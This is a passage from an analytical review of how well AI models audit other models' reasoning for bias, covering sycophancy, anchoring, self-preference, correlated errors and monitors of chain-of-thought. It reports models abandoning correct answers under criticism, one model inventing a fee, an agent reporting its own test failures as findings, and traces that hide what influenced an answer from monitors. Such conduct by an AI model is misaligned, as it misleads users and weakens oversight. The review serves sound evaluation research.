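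The size of the gains is also in doubt. Chang and Geng separately count changed answers across 5,996 trials, about half of which used the firm auditor. In that half, 46 wrong answers became right and 32 right ones became wrong, a net gain of 14, or about 0.5 points. The accuracies in the table imply a net gain of about 124. Chang and Geng don't explain the difference.

A polite auditor led models to abandon 88 correct answers, compared with 32 for the firm auditor. The two auditors corrected about the same number of wrong answers. In one case, Claude had correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that Claude had missed a setup fee, and Claude invented one. Chang and Geng attribute the effect to tone, but in their examples the polite auditor also repeats the wrong hint as something worth considering.

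### Causal questions

Audits helped less when the models had to judge claims about cause and effect. Each short case contained a trap, such as a confounder (a third factor that makes two things appear causally related). In the most demanding version, the auditor named the type of trap and made the audited model draw a causal diagram before concluding. This audit was no longer purely blind, because naming the trap reveals part of the solution.

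| Model | Accuracy before audit | Errors detected | Detected errors left uncorrected | Correct answers abandoned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.9% | 77.4% | 51.1% | 32.4% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 83.2% | 47.9% | 22.3% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | 82.3% | 51.0% | 22.3% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | 91.2% | 49.5% | 29.3% | +9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2% | 87.2% | 55.2% | 21.2% | +8.0 |

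The auditor found most of the errors, but about half of those it found stayed uncorrected. In several of these cases, GPT-4o's output acknowledged that its earlier reasoning was flawed but still did not reach the right answer.

The two models with large gains were also the least accurate initially. If a question has only two possible verdicts, changing answers at random helps a model that is usually wrong. If Claude had changed its wrong answers at the same rate as its right ones, its accuracy would have risen by 7.1 points, close to the actual 8.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 5.4 points, just over half of its gain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a tendency to change answers under criticism rather than an ability to recognise valid criticism.

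A comparison of polite and stern criticism supports this reading. With GPT-4o marking the answers, models corrected 25.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 19.3% of their right ones after polite criticism. Stern criticism raised these figures to 30.7% and 28.8%, and the net gain in right answers fell from 54 to 39.

The number of cases is also uncertain. Chang and Geng report 1,000 per model, but the accuracies and gains all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 226, the size of a subsample mentioned elsewhere in the paper. If 226 is right, the margins of error should be about twice as wide as the published ones.

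The auditor also often named the wrong trap. Its diagnoses of confounding were right 86.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for selection bias and 14.5% for feedback loops. Chang and Geng suggest that wrong labels misdirected some revisions. A checklist audit runs the same risk whenever the auditor has to choose among similar biases.

With rates like these, automatic revision could do more harm than good in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. Suppose the biased answers are wrong and the sound ones are right. The auditor flagged 40 biased answers and 95 sound ones. If the audited model corrected half of those biased answers and abandoned a quarter of the sound ones, it would fix 20 answers and spoil about 24.

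In 51 causal cases, no intervention helped any of the five models. Chang and Geng describe these cases as well-formed reasoning with biased conclusions, and infer that a process audit can't correct a trace that is coherent but wrong. The principle is sound, because a blind auditor has nothing to object to if every step supports the wrong conclusion, but not all 51 cases illustrate it. Eight had no trace to inspect, and in at least two others, the auditor wrote in its notes that the model reached the correct verdict and faulted it only for not naming the confounder.

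### When the trace hides the cue

The Llama example was easy to audit because the model wrote that it was following the user's suggestion. Models often don't say so, and a trace may not include everything that influenced the answer. A model swayed by a patient's opinion might argue for reflux from the burning pain and the recent meal and never mention the opinion, so an auditor would see an ordinary argument.

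In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that biased features of a prompt influenced models' answers but were not mentioned in the written reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the finding to reasoning models in 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently failed to mention what had driven their answers. For some types of hint, the models mentioned the influence only 25% of the time.

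The trace is still more revealing than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of reasoning traces acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to users. But a keyword search doesn't show whether a model relied on a hint or considered and rejected it.

It is difficult to measure how often models acknowledge using a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one method of classifying traces found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint's influence, and another found 82.6%. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that invited the model to agree with someone. The study also found that models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for medical audits, because a trace is likely to leave out cues such as a patient's or colleague's opinion.

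Hidden cues could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 flagged so few traces in the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues. A low number of flags is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Re-running the case without the cue would be a better test, since it doesn't depend on what the model wrote in its trace.

### Omissions are the hardest errors to spot

Even an honest trace can be hard to audit if the error is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 moral scenarios, each combining an image with text. They started with sound explanations written by GPT-4V and altered some of them by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. 800 people each read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six models that can process images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5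 Pro, did a similar task.

| Explanation | People who reported an error | Detection rate across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. They noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident (40.5% across all the explanations, compared with 50.4% for a hedged tone), so a human reviewer may be less critical of a trace that sounds confident.

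Asking repeatedly did not solve the problem. When the auditor checked each explanation five times, it found contradictions every time but missing steps in only 28.4% of attempts. It missed 58% of the missing steps in all five attempts. Park and colleagues point out that a contradiction or an invention appears in the text, whereas spotting an omission requires noticing that something is absent.

The auditor's instructions made a large difference:

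| Prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Specific question about omissions | 90% | 50% |

The list raised detection without adding false alarms, which supports using checklists. The specific question found a few more omissions but wrongly flagged many more sound traces. If 50 of 1,000 traces had a missing step, the specific question would find 45 of them and wrongly flag 475 sound traces, so only 9% of its flags would be right. With the list, 17% would be right. Park and colleagues are inconsistent about which prompt produced their main results for the six models, so the range of 30% to 68% may understate what a well-instructed auditor can do.

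Ignoring a base rate is an error of omission. In the earlier example of a condition that affects 1% of people, a biased trace might read: "The test detects 90% of people who have the condition. This patient tested positive. The patient therefore has about a 90% chance of having it." Both premises are true and the trace contains no contradiction, but the correct answer is 8.3%. To find the error, the auditor has to notice that the trace never uses the 1%. Premature closure is also an error of omission, because the model never considered a diagnosis that it should have.

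It may help to ask the auditor for the specific item that could be missing, such as which base rate the reasoning used and where it entered the calculation. The answer is easier to check than a general verdict on whether something is missing. Park and colleagues did not test probability problems or medical cases, so applying their findings to either is an inference.

### Auditing teams of medical agents

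When several agents discuss a case, an auditor can inspect how they reach agreement as well as what each one writes. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of six medical multi-agent systems on 14,400 cases. Gemini-3-Flash read each discussion at fixed points and looked for ten kinds of failure. It did not intervene, so its verdicts could not affect the diagnosis.

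One of the ten was authority bias. The auditor had to decide whether the agent that combined the team's opinions had accepted a claim because of its content or its source. Accepting a finding because the speaker was "the Radiologist" counted as bias, but not if the agent accepted it because the X-ray showed it. Preferring an answer for its length or jargon also counted as bias.

The auditor flagged authority bias in 28.76% of cases. In one of them, two specialist agents held to their reading of a pelvic scan, but the combining agent adopted the answer of the agent labelled Radiology. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the label added no expertise. That makes the choice harder to defend than deferring to a radiologist in a hospital, which would often be sensible.

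The rate depended on the type of case and the design of the team. It was below 25% on all three sets of text questions and between 41% and 48% on the three sets with images. The rate was 49.44% for the MedAgents system and 10.6% for HealthcareAgent, which combines opinions only once.

Zhu and colleagues report that the bias also grew during discussions, from 35.30% the first time an agent combined the opinions to 68.75% the third time. Teams that agreed early did not reach a third round, so the later figures come from the cases that were hardest to settle. They don't show that longer discussion makes a given case more biased.

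The overall rate is probably too high. Doctors reviewed 20 steps that the auditor had flagged for authority bias and 20 that it had not. They confirmed only 13 of the flags but agreed with the auditor on all 20 unflagged steps. If 65% of all the flags were right, the true rate would be about 19%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, the doctors reviewed single steps instead of whole cases, and they often disagreed with one another about this bias. The auditor could also have missed a fair number of biased steps, since a review of only 20 unflagged steps might not include any of them.

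Another of the ten failures is agents repeating their initial views, which the auditor found in 98.42% of cases. This may be a fair description of how the teams behave, but a flag raised in almost every case can't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check.

Re-running a case would test for authority bias more directly. A developer could keep every agent's findings the same, move the label "Radiologist" from one agent to another, and check whether the final diagnosis shifts toward the newly labeled agent's findings. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) uses a related design that keeps the clinical evidence fixed and changes only the deciding agent's persona.

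## How the choice of auditor and what it sees affect the result

Two auditors can have opposite effects on the same model's answers. In an experiment from July 2026, GPT-4o raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on one set of biased questions from 83.0% to 88.7%, while Kimi-K2.5 lowered it to 40.0%. Yet Kimi had resisted that bias better than GPT-4o when each worked alone. Seeing an earlier verdict can also make an auditor less likely to correct a mistake.

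### The Chain-of-Models experiment

These results come from *Chain-of-Models*, by Qian Wang, Zhanzhi Lou and colleagues. They tested nine models from six families: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The questions covered maths, chemistry, history and psychology, and came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Each prompt contained a cue for one of four biases:

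- For bandwagon bias, it claimed that 87% of respondents had chosen a certain option.
- For authority bias, it claimed that leading professors had chosen it.
- For distraction, it opened with a paragraph of irrelevant information.
- For sycophancy, the user said, "I personally think the answer is option [X]."

An audit had three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-72B read the prompt, wrote out its reasoning and answered.
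2. The auditor read the same prompt, including the cue, followed by Qwen's reasoning and answer.
3. The auditor gave the final answer. Its instructions did not mention bias.

Wang and colleagues used 50 questions per subject for each bias, or 200 per bias. In the table, the first figure is a model's accuracy when it answered alone, and the second is the accuracy of the final answers when it audited Qwen:

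| Model | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no audit | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% → 88.7% | 78.0% → 82.8% | 93.5% → 94.0% | 59.5% → 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% → 41.5% | 50.5% → 58.5% | 93.5% → 79.0% | 62.5% → 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% → 57.5% | 59.0% → 71.5% | 89.5% → 93.0% | 88.5% → 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% → 72.5% | 75.5% → 62.0% | 95.0% → 90.5% | 81.5% → 82.5% |
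| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% → 40.0% | 82.0% → 50.0% | 97.0% → 80.5% | 88.0% → 71.5% |

In 13 of the 20 combinations of auditor and bias, answers audited by a different model family were less accurate than Qwen's own. The researchers nevertheless write that such auditing "consistently" raises accuracy, which is inconsistent with these results from their own study. Averaged over the four biases, GPT-4o raised accuracy from 77.6% to 82.4%, GLM-5 made almost no difference, and the other three auditors lowered it. GPT-4o helped on bandwagon and authority bias but not on sycophancy, the bias to which it was most susceptible itself.

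The experiment measures whether the auditor corrects answers, not whether it detects bias. The auditor never had to label Qwen's reasoning as biased or unbiased, so the results contain no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and an auditor could fix an answer by solving the question from scratch without detecting the bias. The published tables cover only prompts with a cue, so they don't show how often an auditor would change a correct answer to a wrong one when the prompt has no cue.

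### Why a resistant model failed as an auditor

Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate model on bandwagon, authority and distraction when it worked alone, and came within half a point of the best on sycophancy. But when it audited Qwen on the bandwagon questions, it scored 40.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a bias and correcting it in another model are different skills. That may be true, but it doesn't explain so low a score. An auditor that always copied Qwen would have scored about 83%, and one that ignored Qwen's reasoning should have matched the 87.5% Kimi scored alone. To score 40.0%, Kimi must have rejected more than half of Qwen's correct answers.

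The wording of the audit prompt may be partly to blame. In the published template, the auditor has to judge which response is better and give "A or B" as its final choice. This format suits a comparison of two responses but not a question with ten options. If the researchers used the same template for MMLU-Pro, an auditor that followed it literally would be wrong whenever the correct answer was C or later.

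A second experiment is consistent with this explanation. It used pairs of responses with a known human preference, and the user claimed to prefer the other response. "A or B" was the right format here, and Kimi did better as an auditor (52.5%) than alone (42.5%). But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi's accuracy as an auditor was twice as high on distraction as on bandwagon.

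Wang and colleagues also ran chains of six models on the bandwagon questions, with each model auditing the one before. Accuracy was 39.0% with Kimi last, 61.5% with GLM-5 last and 83.5% with Qwen2.5-72B last. The same models scored similarly in the simpler tests, with Kimi at 40.0% and GLM-5 at 57.5% as auditors and Qwen at 83.0% alone. The final model's response to the audit prompt therefore seems to have mattered more than the reasoning it received, although Wang and colleagues credit the best result to putting the most resistant model, Kimi, first.

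### Choosing a different auditor for each bias

Since no auditor was best on every bias, Wang and colleagues wrote a formula for choosing one:

score = 0.2 × d + 0.3 × r + 0.5 × e

Here d is the difference in behaviour between the auditor and the audited model, calculated from their responses to five test prompts. The variable r is the auditor's own accuracy under the bias, and e is the accuracy of the audited answers on half of the questions. The researchers kept the other half for testing.

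For authority bias, GPT-4o had d = 0.065, r = 0.780 and e = 0.825, which gives 0.013 + 0.234 + 0.413 = 0.660. Kimi had d = 0.121, r = 0.820 and e = 0.520, for a score of 0.530. The formula chose GPT-4o for bandwagon, authority and distraction, and GLM-5 for sycophancy. These are the results on the test half:

| Strategy | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
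| No audit | 90.0% | 73.0% | 95.0% | 64.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o for every bias | 89.5% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Auditor chosen by bias | 89.5% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% |

All of the improvement came from the authority and sycophancy biases. Skipping the audit for the other two would have saved compute and raised the average slightly, to 88.8%.

The formula is useful mostly because of e, which comes from trying each auditor out. On authority bias, e alone picks the same auditor as the full formula. Without e, the formula chose Kimi for every bias, and average accuracy fell to 66.0%. A developer who wants to use an audit pass should therefore test candidate auditors on the model they will audit.

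Using Kimi alone would be a cheaper alternative, which the study doesn't discuss. It averaged 88.6% across all the questions, about the same as the best audited result. Wang and colleagues assume that a developer has to keep the audited model for reasons such as cost or an existing contract. But an auditor in this design already reads and answers the whole question, so asking Kimi directly would cost no more than asking GPT-4o or GLM-5 to audit Qwen.

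The study gives no confidence intervals. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so GPT-4o's 5.7-point gain on bandwagon could be chance, and it did not recur on the test half. The two halves were uneven. Qwen's accuracy on authority was 66.5% overall and 73.0% on the test half, which implies about 60% on the other half. GPT-4o's gain on authority and GLM-5's gain on sycophancy are too large to dismiss as chance.

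Choosing an auditor to suit the bias also requires knowing which bias is present. The researchers supplied this information, and suggest that a keyword search could provide it instead. Their search looks for phrases such as "I personally think", which they had put into the prompts, so it would miss a user who hinted at an answer in other words.

They also did not test anchoring or base-rate neglect. The four biases they tested all come from something added to the prompt, which an auditor can discount. In base-rate neglect, the model leaves out information it should use, and the best auditor for authority bias may be poor at detecting that omission.

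### Same family or different family

Wang and colleagues expected an auditor from another family to work better, because models with similar training may share blind spots. To test a same-family auditor, they had Qwen2.5-72B audit Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 83.5% on bandwagon, 74.0% on authority, 92.7% on distraction and 72.5% on sycophancy. GPT-4o did better on the first three when auditing Qwen2.5-72B, and they conclude that same-family auditing is not enough.

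This comparison changes the audited model as well as the auditor. The same-family chain started from a much smaller model, so its auditor read different and probably worse reasoning. A fair test would give the same Qwen2.5-72B traces to another copy of Qwen2.5-72B and to outside models of similar ability.

As they stand, the results don't favour outside auditors in general. The same-family chain averaged 80.7%, higher than the averages of four of the five outside auditors. The results also don't suggest that auditors do better when they behave less like Qwen. GPT-4o, the best auditor on average, was about as close to Qwen in behaviour as models from one family are to each other, while Kimi, the worst, was the most distant.

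One of the study's worked examples is labeled a cross-family correction, but it pairs GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, which are in the same family. GPT-4o mini preferred a plain summary of a racing article for a five-year-old after reading that 90% of annotators had rated it higher. GPT-4o then chose the more playful version, but its prompt left out the claim about annotators and included a note that the earlier reasoning might be biased. The correction may be due more to the missing claim than to the choice of auditor.

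### How an earlier verdict can anchor the auditor

An auditor that reads another model's conclusion may treat it as a starting point, even when it comes without reasoning. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models. Each model scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, the model also read that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which the researchers had drawn at random from the range below the pass mark.

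Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores when shown the earlier score, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable change. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points.

This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was given an earlier score, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring should have lowered the average more when the earlier score was 1.0. GPT-4.1 may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text. On a summary task, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like anchoring. In both cases, GPT-4.1 had no information showing that the earlier score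 was random, and a genuine one would be evidence about the text.

The second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues is closer to an audit. It used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the messages into three categories, and a Llama-3-8B classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 judged 21.6% of those 222 messages correctly without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it was shown that label.

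For the other 219 messages, which Llama had labelled correctly, the researchers invented a wrong label and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of its 167 correct answers changed to the invented label.

These figures show that an earlier verdict influences the auditor, but not that showing it lowers accuracy overall. Without any label, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages correctly (48.8%). Llama's accuracy was 49.7%, so it was reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give its label some weight. The labels shown to GPT-4.1 were all wrong, whereas in practice about half of Llama's labels would have been right, and seeing those might have helped.

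Instructions to ignore the earlier verdict had mixed results. On the summary, a warning did not reduce the effect, and a request to reason step by step increased it. On the messages that Llama had got wrong, each instruction doubled GPT-4.1's success rate from 11.3% to 22.5% when the wrong label was shown. With the same instructions and no label, the success rate was higher, at 29.7% with the warning and 36.9% with step-by-step reasoning. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt where possible.

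### Preference for a model's own output

A developer can also have a model audit its own trace, which avoids running a second model, but models tend to rate their own output highly. An early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), had models score summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the scores. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and one by Claude 2 a 2.0, Claude's normalised score was 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean equal scores. GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own summaries than two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

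A score of 0.4 doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4's summary might have been better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) addresses this by using tasks with checkable answers. Even then, a judge that can't solve a question may approve its own wrong answer just because it looks plausible. To isolate self-preference, researchers would have to check whether the judge approves its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from another model.

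Self-preference would do the most harm where a model's work is inadequate, because a lenient auditor would approve it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Models can also overlook flaws in work they have just done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An auditor that misread the failures in the same way would find the report consistent.

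A different auditor isn't necessarily fairer, because it may be too harsh on reasoning it attributes to someone else, as Vitali and Banaji's experiments on base rates suggest.

### When both models make the same mistake

An auditor can't object to an error it shares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, comparing 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

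Suppose an audited model gets 100 four-option questions wrong, and an auditor answers the same questions independently and flags every disagreement. If the auditor also gets 40 of them wrong, and picks the same wrong option as the model on 60% of those, it misses 24 errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would miss about 13.

Choosing an auditor from another company helps only a little. On the smaller leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. On the larger one, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a base design added another 8. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

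Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. Kim and colleagues compare it with random choice, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. Similarly, if the answer key marks a right option as wrong, good models will agree on it, and the analysis will count this as a shared error.

Shared errors also make a model a lenient judge of weaker ones. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking others, less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

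The problem extends beyond exam questions to scoring work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models on this task with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a decision model called Jev, even when they reasoned at high effort. The study doesn't establish the cause. Unclear criteria, disagreement among the human raters and similar training are all possible.

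Models can share errors, so adding more auditors helps less than their number suggests, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. A contradiction can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer, but a shared error may produce no contradiction. For example, if the auditor and the model it audits both mistake a test's 90% detection rate for the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill, the audit will agree with the trace.

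### Showing the answer, the trace, both or neither

Every auditor needs the question. A developer can decide what else it sees:

| Shown with the question | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The auditor's answer is independent of the original, and a program can compare the two. | The auditor can't say where the reasoning went wrong. |
| Answer only | The auditor has little to read. | The answer can act as an anchor, and there are no steps to check. |
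| Trace only | The auditor can check the steps without seeing the final verdict. | The trace often gives the answer away. |
| Answer and trace | The auditor can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps. | A persuasive argument may add to the pull of the answer. |

No study here compares all four. Kapetanovic and colleagues compared showing an earlier verdict with showing none, and found that a wrong verdict made errors harder to correct. *Chain-of-Models* always showed the trace and the answer together, but it also tested models working alone, which allows a comparison with showing neither. Seeing Qwen's work improved accuracy in 10 of the 20 combinations and lowered it in the other 10. GPT-4o's accuracy rose on all four biases, while Kimi's fell on all four.

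Hiding the answer from the auditor is hard because the reasoning in a trace usually leads towards it. Deleting only the last line leaves plenty of clues, and deleting more may remove the step that contains the error. Hiding the answer would also prevent the auditor from catching cases like the one in the RAudit study, where a model calculated 45 and then answered 50.

Whether to show the auditor the misleading cue is a separate choice. An auditor that reads the original prompt is exposed to the same cue as the audited model. Removing the cue avoids this, but someone has to identify it first, as with re-running a case.

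One way to combine these advantages is to record the auditor's own answer before showing it the trace, so that the first model's answer can't influence it. If the two answers differ, the trace may show where the reasoning diverged. The auditor might then favor its own answer, so a person should settle the most important disagreements. If both models make the same mistake, their answers will agree and the comparison won't reveal it.

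## Smaller, faster models as auditors of larger ones

A small model can find many of a larger model's errors, but it usually misses more than a large auditor would. No published test appears to measure how well small models detect anchoring or base-rate neglect in a larger model's reasoning. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics, where small models approve more faulty work than large ones do but raise few extra false alarms. Even so, a small auditor can help a developer decide which answers deserve an expensive check.

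### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need a small auditor, a larger audited model, answers with a known bias, and separate detection and false-alarm rates. The same traces should also go to a large auditor, because a low detection rate may only mean the errors are hard to see.

The main difficulty is identifying which answers are biased. Paired prompts show how often a cue changes the answer, but not which answers it changed. In the earlier example, the model diagnosed reflux eight times with the patient's remark and three times without it. The remark probably caused about five of the eight diagnoses, but there is no way to tell which five. The detection rate therefore needs a correction for answers the model would have given anyway.

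In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to 150 medical exam questions, sometimes by claiming that doctors most often make a certain diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then checked the models' reasoning traces for signs that the suggestion had influenced them. Training the audited models to write shorter traces mostly did not hide the influence, except when the traces became very short. But the audited models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show how well a small auditor works on a larger model. The claim about doctors also tests whether a model relies too much on a stated base rate, which is the opposite of neglecting one.

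*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports the test closest to anchoring. Seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, rated essays, job applicants, triage cases and creative writing from 1 to 10. Some prompts included an irrelevant detail, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. Duzan and Stickland kept the details that reliably moved a model's ratings by at least half a point, then asked an auditor based on GPT-5 whether the detail had influenced each rating.

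The auditor scored 0.49 for the ratings, on a scale that accounts for both detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.16 when the models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book. This auditor was not small, and the researchers had told it which detail to look for. A small auditor without that help would probably do worse.

Instructions to stay on topic lowered detection on the everyday choices from 16% to 5%, although the irrelevant details still changed the models' choices. A developer who tells a model to ignore such details may therefore get answers that are just as biased, with traces that no longer mention those details.

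### Small checkers in mathematics

Mathematics allows a more complete test because experts can identify which steps are wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps and found 780 of them faulty, including every step that relied on an earlier mistake. The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers.

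For each checker, they published the ordinary mean (A) and the harmonic mean (H) of its accuracy on sound steps and its accuracy on faulty steps. These two averages are enough to recover the separate accuracies:

accuracies = A ± √(A² − A × H)

For Llama-3.3-70B, A is 54.3% and H is 18.4%, so the accuracies are 98.4% and 10.1%. The larger figure must be for sound steps, because Pandit and colleagues report that weak checkers approved nearly everything. The table assumes that the stronger checkers also did better on sound steps:

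| Checker | Faulty steps detected | False alarms on sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 67% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% |

The checkers differed far more in the errors they missed than in their false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 was especially bad at checking the work of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its own errors were the easiest for all three models to find. A small auditor may therefore struggle both because it is less able and because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot.

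gpt-oss-20B found far more errors than Llama-3.3-70B, so size was not decisive. But gpt-oss-20B is a reasoning model, and its harmonic mean fell from 70.9% at its high reasoning setting to 59.7% at its low one. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements did not close the gap. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports a similar benefit from reasoning when Qwen3-4B judged other models' answers. When prompts contained biasing details, its accuracy was 83% to 91% without thinking and 91% to 94% with it. A small model that reasons before judging may therefore be a better auditor than one that answers at once.

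### Twelve prompts for one checker

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters checked olympiad-level proofs that people had already graded. On average, the smaller models missed faulty proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also more likely to change their verdict when asked again about the same proof.

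In some of these misses, the checker repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or filled a gap with its own reasoning and then approved the proof as if it had been complete.

Better prompts helped a great deal. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for instructions that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 faulty proofs. The search produced 12 prompts. For all but 3 of the proofs (the paper's introduction gives 5), at least one prompt led the model to the error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found only 108 errors. Another prompt made use of the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to try to repair each proof and reject any that needed repairs.

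The 137 out of 140 figure is a best case, because the agent refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Individual prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and a system that rejected a proof whenever any prompt did would reject at least as many. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B also found 137 errors, but Qwen3.5-35B found only 90.

To reduce the false alarms, the researchers built a second set of prompts. They call the model 12 times per proof, five of them with the same general prompt, and accept the proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one dataset, this raised the average of Qwen3.5-35B's accuracies on correct and faulty proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the same as the frontier models' average.

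Calling a small model 12 times can use up much of the money it saves. In their RAudit study, Chang and Geng put the cost of GPT-5.2 at about 17 times that of GPT-4o. At that ratio, 12 calls to GPT-4o cost 71% as much as one call to GPT-5.2.

### When a stronger judge disagrees

A weak judge can also give the wrong impression of whether an audit works. Chang and Geng collected five models' answers to causal questions before and after criticism, then had both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge them. They called a model "discerning" if it abandoned less than a quarter of its correct answers and corrected more answers than it spoiled, and "sycophantic" if it abandoned more than a quarter and spoiled more than it corrected.

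Claude 3.5 Sonnet was discerning with GPT-4o as judge but sycophantic with GPT-5.2 as judge. The share of its correct answers that it abandoned rose from 17.1% to 33.3%, and the net effect of criticism changed from a gain of 30 correct answers to a loss of 11. On balance, criticism helped four of the five models with GPT-4o as judge, but only Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-5.2.

Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge missed sycophancy. This assumes that GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, was right, but the disagreement only proves that at least one judge was wrong about many answers. GPT-5.2 is more likely to be right, but it could be too strict. People could check this by marking a sample of the disputed answers. Until then, a developer shouldn't rely on a small model both to audit answers and to measure whether the audit improved them.

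### What carries over from mathematics to judgement

One argument for small auditors is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Pandit and colleagues support this by showing that when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually larger than the share they had got right. But this is a weak test, because if 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that approves every step will also judge 60% of them correctly.

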